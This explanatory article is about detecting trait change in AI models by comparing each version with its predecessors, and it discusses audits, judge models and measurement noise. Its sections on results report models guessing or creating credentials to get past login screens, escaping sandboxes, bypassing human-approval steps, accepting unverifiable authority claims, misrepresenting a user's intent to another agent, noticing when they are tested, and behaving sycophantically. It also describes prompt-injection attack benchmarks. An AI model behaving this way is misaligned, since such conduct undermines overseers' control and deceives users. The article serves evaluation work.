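# Using earlier model versions as the baseline for detecting trait change in AI models

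## What does it mean to measure a model against its own earlier versions?

Developers of AI models release new versions every few months, sometimes every few weeks, and usually test how each one behaves before release. A common way to interpret the results is to compare them with those of earlier versions. Suppose a new version of a chat model agrees with mistaken users in 25% of test conversations, in which the user insists that a wrong date or a wrong dose is right. We can't tell from that figure alone whether 25% is high, because the mistakes may be subtle enough to fool an expert or they may be blunders, and other models may agree 5% of the time or 60%. But if the previous version agreed in 18% of the same conversations, and the gap is too large to be chance, we know that the new version yields to mistaken users more often than the one it replaces.

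A trait, or disposition, is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Using the word does not imply that a model has an inner life. A version is one released model, with its weights (the numbers learned in training) and the settings it runs with. Two versions with the same weights can score differently if their settings differ. In September 2026, Anthropic released a single set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the pair, Fable did slightly worse than Mythos on misaligned behaviour. Fable's safeguards pass some requests to older models, which answered a few that Mythos would have refused.

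An audit is a planned set of tests of a model's behaviour, scored on one or more traits. Each test situation is called a scenario, or item. Large audits produce more conversations than people can read, so another AI model, called a judge model, reads each transcript and scores it according to instructions.

### Three example traits

Sycophancy is the trait in the opening case. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, defines it as a bias towards agreeing with the user, in which the model fits its answers to the user's stated beliefs or preferences even when this makes the answers less truthful. A test might have a user claim that the Great Fire of London happened in 1606, add that a teacher confirmed it, and keep insisting; the judge records whether the model withdraws its correct answer. Anthropic's own audit uses a broader definition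 that covers unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Apologising repeatedly for a typo is sycophantic under that definition but probably not under Lin's.

Deference is readiness to give way to someone who claims authority. For example, a model that manages a company's files might get a message from a stranger who says he works in IT security, has clearance, and needs the payroll folder. The model cannot check these claims. The nearest measure in Anthropic's audit is "accepting unverifiable authorization", where a model treats such a claim as verified and does what it would otherwise decline to do. It makes sense to score deference separately from sycophancy because the stranger has offered no opinion for the model to flatter.

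Risk appetite is willingness to accept some chance of a bad outcome for a gain. For example, a model asked to free up disk space might find a large folder that is probably a duplicate, and it can either delete the folder or ask first. Anthropic's closest measure is "reckless tool-use", which covers consequential actions that go beyond the request and could be hard to reverse. Lin points out a problem with using questions about gambles instead. A model may simply calculate the expected value when the researcher meant to measure risk aversion, but if the prompt spells out the task too firmly, the researcher ends up measuring how well the model follows instructions.

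### What gives a score its meaning

Educational testing distinguishes three kinds of score. A norm-referenced score compares the test-taker with a population, such as a pupil who read better than 80% of her age group. A criterion-referenced score compares the test-taker's performance with a fixed description of what they should be able to do, usually with a pass mark. A self-referenced score compares the test-taker with their own earlier results.

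Lin argues that the tables of human scores that come with personality tests, the obvious source of a norm, do not transfer to models. Psychologists validated the tests on people, and the same score could mean something else for a model. According to the review, models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. In one set of moral dilemmas, many of the models' preferences reversed when researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Items from well-known inventories also appear word for word in the web text that models train on, so a coherent personality profile may only reproduce patterns in that text. Even a sound human norm could be the wrong standard. If people gave way to a mistaken friend 40% of the time (an invented figure), a model that did so 25% of the time would do better than the average person but still give way too often for someone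 asking about a drug dose.

Rival models avoid part of this, because one audit can run on all of them, but they still make a poor population. There are few of them, and they may well share faults because they are trained on much of the same text. The pool also changes whenever a competitor releases a model. In another invented example, four rivals score 30%, 34%, 38% and 41%, and our version scores 25%, the best of the five. A month later, two of the rivals release new versions that score 12% and 15%, and our model drops to third place without having changed.

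Models from different developers are also hard to test under equal conditions. Anthropic published results from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan ran on resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to that attack. Anthropic believed the other developers' models were tested through their public endpoints, which may add safeguards. Differences in the scores might therefore come from the models or from the software around them.

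A fixed target would be the most useful standard if somebody could defend one. Zero looks about right for the mistaken-user test, but not for deference or risk-taking. A model that deferred to nobody would ignore the business that deploys it, and a model that took no risks at all would never touch a file. The right level for these traits lies somewhere in the middle and depends on the job. Targets have proved hard to define even for capabilities, where one might hope for more agreement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next pair of models, the blogger thezvi accepted Anthropic's judgement that the new model fell short of its higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody had made clear what number would have crossed it.

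The remaining option is to compare a model with its own past. A self-referenced norm is a standard for interpreting a score, drawn from the same model family's earlier scores. The baseline version is the earlier version, or set of versions, that supplies those scores. A big advantage of this norm is that some faults in the test cancel out. If the judge model is three points too harsh on both versions, subtracting one score from the other removes the error, even if nobody knows about it. This works only if the fault is the same for both versions.

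Educators call measurement against one's own earlier results "ipsative", from the Latin *ipse*, self. Literature searches for the term can be confusing, because in psychometrics it usually refers to forced-choice questionnaires. On these, the respondent picks between statements and the scores on all the scales add up to a constant, so a rise in one trait's score forces a fall in another's. Comparing an old and a new model version on the same audit doesn't impose this constraint.

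### Absolute scores and differences

Anthropic says that the absolute values of its audit scores are often difficult to interpret, and that the scores are "valuable primarily for comparing models". The judge model scores every transcript on several dozen dimensions and abstains only where a dimension could not apply, so even a conversation about personal finances is scored for harmful sexual content and political propaganda. The average score on any dimension therefore depends on how many scenarios gave the audited model an opportunity to show that behaviour.

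In a made-up example, an audit has 100 scenarios, and a judge scores sycophancy in each from 1 (none) to 10. Twenty of the scenarios give the model an opportunity to be sycophantic. The old version averages 4 on those twenty and 1 on the rest, so its overall score is (20 × 4 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 1.6. The new version averages 5 on the twenty and 1 on the rest, so its overall score is 1.8. If the designers replace some of the other scenarios so that forty give this opportunity, the old version scores 2.2 and the new one 2.6. Both scores rise even though neither version has changed, which is Anthropic's point about absolute values.

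The new version scores higher than the old one on both audits, but the gap doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4. Readers of a bar chart may forget that the order of two versions is more reliable than the size of the gap between them. An average gap of 0.2 may come from a full-point gap in the one-fifth of scenarios that matter. Even the order is reliable only if the new version is worse in every kind of scenario. If it is worse in some and better in others, a different mix of scenarios can reverse the result.

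Anthropic's training records show how much the mix of training environments matters. Models practise tasks in these simulated settings, and the company ran a classifier over the episodes to find cases where a model used or looked for credentials it should not have had. The classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of environments that the earliest models in the comparison had also trained in, but the rate was 0.43% over its full training mix, which included newer environments.

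### Successive versions as cohorts

The idea of self-reference comes from testing people, and it assumes that the same individual is tested each time, an assumption that fits models badly. A pupil who sits a reading test in March and again in June is one person with one history, but a new model version may have different training data, a different network size and a different training recipe, and its weights may not be derived from its predecessor's at all. Comparing versions is more like comparing two successive years of school-leavers, who took the same exam at the same school but are different people and followed different curricula.

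Each model in Anthropic's comparison of training episodes had a different mix of environments, and the company warns that this may account for some of the difference between the models. In 2026 it also found that around half of its computer-use environments rewarded cheating or left room for it, and it temporarily withdrew them from future runs. Later versions will therefore have been trained differently from Mythos 5.1. If a release is a light retraining of existing weights, it is roughly accurate to think of the two versions as one individual growing older. But outsiders can rarely judge how different two versions are overall, and Anthropic describes its training data only as a proprietary mix.

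In other respects, models are easier to test than people. Saved weights do not change, so a developer that has kept an old version can run it today on the same test as the new one, whereas a person can no longer be tested as they were a year ago. A version also retains nothing from earlier audits, provided that those conversations are kept out of its training, so the practice effects that complicate repeated tests of people need not arise.

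Some of the borrowed statistics still apply despite the disanalogy. The standard error of a difference, which is the typical size of the chance error in the gap between two scores, depends on how many scenarios and repeat runs went into each score and how widely the results scatter, not on whether the scores belong to one person or two strangers. Matching the versions scenario by scenario also still works, as it does for any two test-takers who take the same test.

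Lin separates three forms of reliability: whether scores repeat when the same test runs again, whether they hold up under equivalent wordings, and whether different items for one trait agree with each other. All three make sense for a single version, but the coefficients that psychologists quote are harder to apply. A reliability of 0.8 conventionally means that 80% of the spread in scores across people reflects real differences between them, and a single version has no such spread. Formulas for deciding whether a single patient has changed often use such a coefficient. For a model, the analyst has to use the error measured by rerunning the test instead, and has to do this for each version because, as Lin notes, evidence of reliability for one version doesn't carry over to the next.

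Lin warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, because the resulting confidence interval is far too narrow. How much this matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that the new version gives way more often than the old one in scenarios like these, the scenarios are the sample, and testing many of them is enough. But a claim that a new training method makes models sycophantic requires a sample of models, and this comparison has only one per method, no matter how many conversations are run.

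Growth curves are the method least suited to comparing model versions, because they assume a single subject that develops over time. A line through the scores of five versions describes a series of products. That can be useful, but the slope doesn't correspond to a process inside any one model, and a change in the training recipe could put the sixth version's score almost anywhere. "The model has become more sycophantic" is shorthand for a successor scoring higher on sycophancy than its predecessor.

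### Direction and acceptability

Comparing a model with its own earlier versions shows the direction in which a trait has changed, but not whether its current level is acceptable. For example, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that the model had achieved the best scores of any model to date on Anthropic's behavioural audit. This is only a ranking, and a model could rank first even if every model in the series scored poorly.

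The clearest illustration is Anthropic's testing of computer use, where a model operates a graphical desktop. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, staff reviewing episodes by hand noticed that some environments presented the model with a login screen but no credentials. Models that guessed common ones, such as "admin" with "admin123", did better, and in extreme cases a model created new access keys to get past the screen. Anthropic then built an evaluation from environments that had not shown this fault in training. Every production Claude model tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in 100% of runs.

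Mythos 5.1 shows no change from its predecessors here. Every version gets the worst score the test can register, so the comparison could not have revealed a deterioration either. People found the fault because they had a criterion, however informal, for what a model ought to do at a login screen. Anthropic had used older models to check the environments before training, but those models were not capable enough to find some of the loopholes.

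Improvement over earlier versions also leaves open whether the current behaviour is acceptable. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports results from a different test, of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Yet 3.1% is still more than fifty scenarios, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm an escape would do in real use. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic thinks makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

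Regularly reporting changes may also make readers less aware of the absolute level. thezvi raised this concern about the Mythos 5.2 card, where Anthropic presents its alignment risk argument as a set of differences from the previous model. He liked the format and thought frequent releases more or less require it, but he feared that people would dismiss each marginal change and so rely on old arguments for too long. His concern was about risk arguments, but it also applies fairly well to trait scores, since each small rise in a series can seem minor while nobody examines the total.

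## How do developers and outside testers make the comparison?

Anthropic's September 2026 audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 started from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions. Some set up an attempt to misuse the model, some give it an opportunity to misbehave, and some are routine requests from simulated users. Others are exploratory, meant to bring out behaviour that is surprising but not necessarily harmful.

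An investigator model turns one description into a test. It can write the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model before any user arrives), play the user, and invent tools and their results. It can write earlier turns in the tested model's name, a technique called prefilling. It can also rewind and try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of separate conversations. In some sessions, the tested model operates a real but isolated computer through a simple Linux desktop or coding software such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

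Suppose a description reads "a contractor wants the customer list and says the manager has approved it" (an invented example). The investigator sets the tested model up as a small firm's office assistant and asks for the list. If the model refuses, the investigator rewinds the conversation and adds an email that seems to come from the manager. A separate judge model then scores the transcript on every dimension, giving perhaps 6 out of 10 for accepting unverifiable authorization and 1 for sycophancy. The investigator then uses the same description to test the older models in separate sessions.

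Anthropic reports about 4,100 sessions for each model, old and new, so it evidently put the older models through the current audit instead of copying scores from their old cards. The new model and the three it is compared with, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, went through more than 16,000 sessions in total. A model's score on a dimension is its average over all its sessions. Anthropic adds a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that in repeated testing it would contain the true average 95% of the time.

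Two versions tested from the same description still have different conversations, because the investigator improvises in response to each model. A fixed script would make the comparison more controlled, but it couldn't follow up when a model wavers. Anthropic also starts some tests by replaying recorded internal sessions, but does so sparingly, partly because one model's transcript is unlike anything a newer model would have produced.

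Mythos 5 was one of the models being compared, and it also judged the sessions and served as an investigator, alongside a variant of it without safeguards. Anthropic tests for one kind of favouritism by having a model grade the same transcript twice, once when told that Claude wrote it and once when told that another developer's model did. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by about 0.1 points out of 10, and it was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. This implies that Mythos 5 showed no clear bias, which is mildly reassuring about its use as a judge. But every model in the audit was a Claude model, and the test wouldn't detect a judge that prefers its own habits to those of other Claude models.

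### Results for Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour, which covers both helping with misuse and taking harmful actions on the model's own initiative. Anthropic shows the audit scores in charts and describes the gaps with phrases such as "slight regression". Many of the charts cut off the vertical axis below the maximum of 10, which makes small gaps visible but also makes them look larger than they are.

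Of the three example traits, deference deteriorated most clearly. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5 did, and about as readily as Mythos 5. Anthropic called this worrying because such claims led the model to take part in harmful actions. Mythos 5.1 was also slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass steps that require human approval, though less willing than Mythos 5.

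Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models. The result for risk appetite is less specific because Anthropic grouped reckless tool use with other measures. It found Mythos 5.1 broadly similar to recent models on this group, apart from a "significantly lower" tendency to ignore explicit constraints. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether "significantly" refers to a statistical test or just means "a lot".

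Anthropic also uses the pattern of differences across dimensions to guess at their cause. Mythos 5.1 bypassed approval steps slightly more often than Opus 5 but was slightly less prone to probe the limits of its permissions without a reason. The company takes this as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is overeager to finish tasks and isn't seeking more control over its surroundings. That seems plausible to me, but it rests on two small differences, either of which could be due to chance.

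The audit found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than earlier models, but the model did less well on MASK, a public benchmark the company also ran, which establishes what a model believes and then pushes it to contradict that belief. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 held to its beliefs less often than any Claude model released since Mythos Preview in April 2026. The drop came from system prompts that told the model to assert falsehoods, for example that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the claim was false but went along because it judged the harm to be low. The two results are compatible because the audit's main measure of deception covers lies that nobody asked for, while MASK covers lies under instruction, which arguably makes it better evidence of deference than of honesty.

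On character, Mythos 5.1 scored worse than Mythos 5 for warmth and humour and for moralising. A model that flatters less may also seem colder, so anyone tracking sycophancy would want to check the warmth score too.

Anthropic left at least one audit result out of its written account. Before publication, it asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the alignment section with its internal discussions. The model's review noted that the draft omitted a borderline result on a sensitive-content dimension, and Anthropic replied that it had left the result out because it was within noise. Omitting such a result is reasonable for a single release, but small changes can add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three successive releases each score 0.05 points higher than the one before, and the margin of error on any difference is 0.08. Each increase is small enough to leave out, yet the last release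 is 0.15 points above the starting version, well outside the margin.

### Giving two versions the same tasks

For one behaviour, Anthropic matched the tasks more closely. Models in training sometimes reason about how an unseen grader will mark their work, even when the prompt doesn't mention one. To test whether Mythos 5.1 does this more than Opus 5, Anthropic chose tasks from 16 coding environments where such reasoning was common. It took Mythos 5.1's transcripts from training, had Opus 5 attempt the same tasks, and gave both sets of transcripts to the same judge. The two models mentioned graders at similar rates.

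Matching the tasks was important here because how often a model mentions a grader depends heavily on the task. Early in Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards successful attempts), most of its long coding episodes mentioned one. In environments that train for alignment, around 5% of episodes did at the end of training.

The match wasn't perfect, because Mythos 5.1's transcripts came from a model still in training, whereas Opus 5 was finished. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1's rate stayed fairly constant during training, which makes this less of a concern. Choosing environments where models often mention graders also limits the conclusion, because if both models do so in most episodes, there is little room for a difference to appear. Anthropic also makes a looser comparison on training environments that several versions shared.

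Even with identical tasks, it matters which model answers. Gray Swan, the security firm behind the prompt-injection benchmark, also built an automated attacker called Shade, which makes 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 9.70% against Fable 5. These similar figures mostly compare an older model, Opus 4.8, with itself, because Fable's safeguards passed most requests to it. Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses in the Fable 5.1 test and 99% in the Fable 5 test. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests directly, and no attack succeeded in any of them.

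The way results are presented can overstate a difference between models. In computer-use scenarios, the same attacker, Shade, succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. Anthropic's tables put the best score in bold regardless of the margin of error, so someone skimming them would conclude that Fable 5.1 is more resistant to attack. The text beside the table describes the two models as comparable and the difference as indistinguishable from noise.

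Anthropic also monitors how its staff use new models, though it can't hold the tasks constant there. In one case, a user typed only "post", and Fable 5.1, writing as the user, told a second AI agent that the user had personally written the code review it was about to publish. A safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic thought Fable 5.1 might distort users' intentions in this way slightly more often than its predecessor. But the company had also changed its safeguards and its instructions to such agents, so it couldn't tell whether the model was responsible.

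### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of these designs can detect change in a trait that nobody scores. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model flattered them excessively and, as VentureBeat (2025) reported, even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the training and testing. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment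 was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. The users who got the update seemed to like it.

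An A/B test compares a new model directly with its predecessor, and in some ways does this very well, because both versions serve real users over the same period. OpenAI's test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. It also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on this test, so a rise in sycophancy could have appeared in the results as an improvement.

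OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of the checks before launch. Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, did raise concerns. Some were worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good quantitative results over these impressions.

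By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI therefore could have used the previous version as a baseline throughout. If it had run a few hundred conversations with mistaken users on both versions, it might well have seen the rise in sycophancy before launch.

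OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, whereas it had previously used tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good, and planned an optional early trial for some releases. It did not say how large a rise in sycophancy would stop a release.

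A sycophancy test would probably have caught this failure, but the next one may involve a trait that nobody has thought to score. The main argument for keeping hands-on testers is that they can notice a change before anyone has named it. Their impressions are hard to compare across versions, though, because they depend on who is testing and what that person remembers of the old model.

### What outside testers add

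Outside testers may notice things the developer's own tests miss. A partner testing Fable 5.1 before release let the model send code to a compiler outside its sandbox. According to Anthropic, in one of thousands of trials Fable 5.1 used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its records of Fable 5 and found that the older model had done the same.

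Without that search, the incident would have looked like a new behaviour in Fable 5.1. The search results give no evidence of change, although one event in thousands of trials is far too little to show that the two rates are equal. Opus 5 can't be added to the comparison because the partner tested it after fixing the hole. Storing old transcripts costs little, and in this case it made it possible to check for a behaviour that no one had thought to look for when Fable 5 was tested.

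Outside testers don't always get the version the public gets. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. So did Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. But thezvi points out that METR received an early version stronger at AI research than the released model. If a tester compares an early copy of a new model with the finished version of an old one, the difference includes whatever the developer changed in the last weeks of training.

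The way an outside tester builds a test can also favour newer models. For its prompt-injection benchmark, Gray Swan collects attacks from public competitions in which people try to break particular models. Those models tend to do worse on the benchmark because many of the attacks were tailored to them. If they are the older versions, the new version looks better than it should. Anthropic now reports results only for models that weren't in the competitions. Among those, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 6.5% against Fable 5 and 4.8% against Opus 5. This shortens the history available for comparison, because it excludes some older models.

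People outside a company can run their own behavioural audits with Petri, an open-source tool. Anthropic has used it too, and its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview has a section headed "External comparisons using Petri". An outsider can choose the scenarios and the judge, and can test the old and new versions in the same way for as long as the developer keeps both available. The outsider still can't see the training data or run the model without the public service's safeguards.

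Some outsiders examine what developers publish instead of running tests. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi concluded from OpenAI's system card that GPT-5.5's alignment seemed similar to that of previous models. This is a useful second opinion, but it is one person's overall judgement rather than a measured difference on any trait.

### Comparisons across the 2026 releases

Anthropic's 2026 announcements form a rough sequence of comparisons. In June it described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as similar to that of Opus 4.8. In July it called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, ahead of Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1, announced on 1 September, scored slightly behind Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 ranked first three weeks later. These differences can't simply be added up, because the audit itself was changing. For Mythos Preview it had about 2,300 sessions from 1,150 descriptions,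 a little over half the later number, according to the online summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*.

Whether a release is better or worse also depends on which model it is compared with. Mythos 5.1 is an improvement within its own product line but slightly worse than the most recent model in another. Similarly, the sandbox test figure for Mythos 5.2 was 3.1%, far below the 21% for Mythos 5.1 but close to those Help Net Security gives for two other recent models, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by roughly four scenarios, so most of the improvement had already appeared in Opus 5.5, which came out seven weeks before Mythos 5.2.

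In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic compares the model mainly with Opus 5 on the standard safety tests. Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower on election integrity, but the difference was within the margin of error. In longer conversations, its handling of biological weapons improved, while its handling of surveillance and influence operations got worse. An average over all topics would have hidden these changes.

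The same card shows why one score is rarely enough. As an agent, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate of any model in the comparison and refused malicious requests at the lowest. Both results could come from a single change, a greater readiness to do what the user asks, even though they look like an improvement and a deterioration when taken separately.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presented the newest pair of models on 9 November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the share of audit transcripts that scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness of being tested, from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. These percentages are easier to interpret than an average score such as 2.3 (an invented figure), because Anthropic defines what a score of 6 means.

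The table lists the main comparisons and whether the published results come with intervals.

| Who compares | What they measure | Earlier or other versions | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, audit of Mythos 5.1 | Several dozen dimensions, including sycophancy and acceptance of unverifiable authorization | Opus 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 | 95%, on charts |
| Anthropic, matched coding tasks | Mentions of an unseen grader | Opus 5 | 95%, on a chart |
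| Gray Swan, Shade attacks on coding | Share of attacks that succeed | Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | None in the table of results |
| Anthropic, summary of the Opus 5.5 card | Responses to harmful requests, election integrity, political even-handedness | Mainly Opus 5 | None, but one result described as within the margin of error |
| Anthropic, sandbox test of Mythos 5.2, reported by Help Net Security | Use of credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 | None reported |
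| OpenAI, GPT-4o update of April 2025 | User ratings, preferences and usage, with no test of sycophancy | The GPT-4o version then in use | None published |

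## How much does a score vary when the model has not changed?

The simplest way to find out is to test the same version twice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Do AI Personas Grow?*, 2026) did this as a control in a study of whether life events such as divorce or promotion alter the personality a model acts out. They wrote descriptions of 100 characters and had eight models play each one while filling in the BFI-44, a personality questionnaire with 44 statements to rate from 1 to 5. Each model then filled it in again as the same characters, in a fresh conversation, with no life event in between.

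The average change in a trait score, ignoring direction, ranged from 0.025 points for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.080 points for Grok-4.3. Each trait score averages eight to ten answers, so a one-point change in one answer moves the score by about 0.11. The average changes are therefore equivalent to one answer moving by one point in about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's trait scores and almost three-quarters of Grok-4.3's.

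The researchers ran the questionnaires at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects each word choice, and at zero a model should always pick the most probable word, so the answers on the two questionnaires should match. In practice they may not, because the systems that serve a model can introduce small differences between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy varied between runs at temperature zero with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of up to nine percentage points.

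The main results are easy to misread without the retest. GPT-5.5's scores moved by 0.100 points on average after a life event, but they moved by 0.064 with no event. Scores for InternLM3-8B, a much smaller model, moved by 0.237 after an event and 0.028 without one. A shift of 0.1 points is therefore not far above the noise for GPT-5.5 but well above it for InternLM3-8B.

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave another personality questionnaire five times to each of four models and two agent systems, shuffling the order of the answer options, and described the variation as minimal. But stable questionnaire scores are weak evidence of stable behaviour. When Wang and colleagues also had their models choose between actions in concrete situations, changes in those choices hardly correlated with changes in the questionnaire scores (between 0.003 and 0.105). An audit of sycophancy or deference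 also has more sources of random variation than a questionnaire, because an investigator model improvises the conversation and a judge model scores it.

### Sampling of answers

Models usually run at a temperature above zero, so the same version can give different answers to the same scenario. To measure how much the scores vary, a tester gives one version each scenario several times in separate conversations, calculates the variance of the scores for each scenario, and averages these variances.

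In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of four small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Differences between the questions accounted for 74% to 96% of the variance in single answers, depending on the model, and chance accounted for the other 4% to 26%. Scores on most questions did not vary. Llama 3 got 906 questions wrong every time and 524 right every time, so the noise came from the other 570. If traits behave in the same way, an audit with mostly borderline cases will be noisier than one with mostly clear ones.

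Cacioli also compared single runs of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 at temperature zero. The answers to 329 questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but for 83 of these questions, a quarter, the ten-run data showed no change beyond noise. The single-run comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the ten-run data did show a change. Someone who reads the scenarios where two versions differ will probably find plausible explanations for differences that are only chance.

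Newer models may vary less. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a general conversation test, ten times each. On the test's 10-point scale, the variance between answers to the same question was 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.08 for GPT-5.2, and the estimates for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were zero. This may be partly because some judges scored the stronger models close to 10, which leaves little room for variation. Sycophancy scores near the middle of their scale could vary more.

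Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this variation. Suppose a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time at its normal temperature. At temperature zero, it would answer yes every time. The score would then be the same on every run, but it would no longer describe the model that people use. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature to zero also triples the variance between questions, because the model always gives the answer it previously only favored.

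### Choice and wording of scenarios

The more the average score differs between scenarios, the more the overall average depends on which scenarios the tester picked. Messing tested models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the mean score.

How much a score varies depends on how much the scenarios differ from one another. Besides MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues used MindEval, which has 50 simulated therapy sessions. The variance between scenarios ranged from 0.39 to 1.53 on MT-Bench and from 0.005 to 0.034 on MindEval. MindEval's shorter scale, from 1 to 5, explains only a small part of the gap. The researchers attribute the gap to MindEval's design, in which every scenario tests the same skills with a different patient. Such similar scenarios give a small standard error, but it applies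 only to scenarios of that kind.

The effect of wording needs to be tested separately, by giving the same model version several paraphrases of each scenario. Messing tried four variants of the MMLU prompt, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Wang and colleagues reworded the life events in their study and checked 55 combinations of event and trait. The average size of the trait changes stayed almost the same, but the direction of change matched across the two wordings in only 80% to 93% of the combinations, depending on the model.

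Other tests are more sensitive to wording. Messing cites work by Romanou and colleagues (2026) in which rewordings that kept the meaning accounted for nearly half of the variance in performance. Results differ so much that a tester can't use a figure from someone else's benchmark. Paraphrasing is also harder for traits than for exam questions. Changing "I'm fairly sure it was 1606" to "I'm certain it was 1606" puts more pressure on the model, so it arguably creates a new scenario.

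### The investigator's path

When an investigator model writes the user's messages, those messages change from run to run along with the tested model's answers. One way to measure how much this adds to the variance is to run the whole session several times against one version, then keep each conversation fixed up to the tested model's last answer and resample only that answer. Any extra variance in the full runs comes from differences earlier in the conversation, including the tested model's own earlier answers.

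MindEval provides the closest recent measurement because its sessions are ten-turn conversations with a patient played by a model, and Zhu and colleagues repeated each session five times. Scores for the same scenario had a standard deviation of about 0.04 points on the 5-point scale for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 0.32 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In four of the five models, repeating a scenario changed the score at least as much as switching to a different scenario did.

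These figures include variation from both the synthetic patient's choices and the tested model's. They may also understate how much scores vary in an alignment audit. Unlike the synthetic patient, an audit's investigator tries to provoke misconduct, rewinding and trying again, and may get a serious failure in one session and nothing in the next.

### The judge's inconsistency

A judge model can give the same transcript different scores on different occasions. Rescoring saved transcripts measures this variation directly, since nothing else changes. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a sycophancy judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation for a single response was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The responses represented levels of sycophancy from −3 to +3,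 so an error of a full point is large. Yet the judge ranked the responses almost equally well at every temperature.

Other tests have found individual verdicts unreliable. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three judges gave the same judgement on all three runs for only 61% of MT-Bench cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges picked the better of two answers on 29 tasks. Each changed its verdict about 14% of the time on average, and one did so 56% of the time on a single reasoning task.

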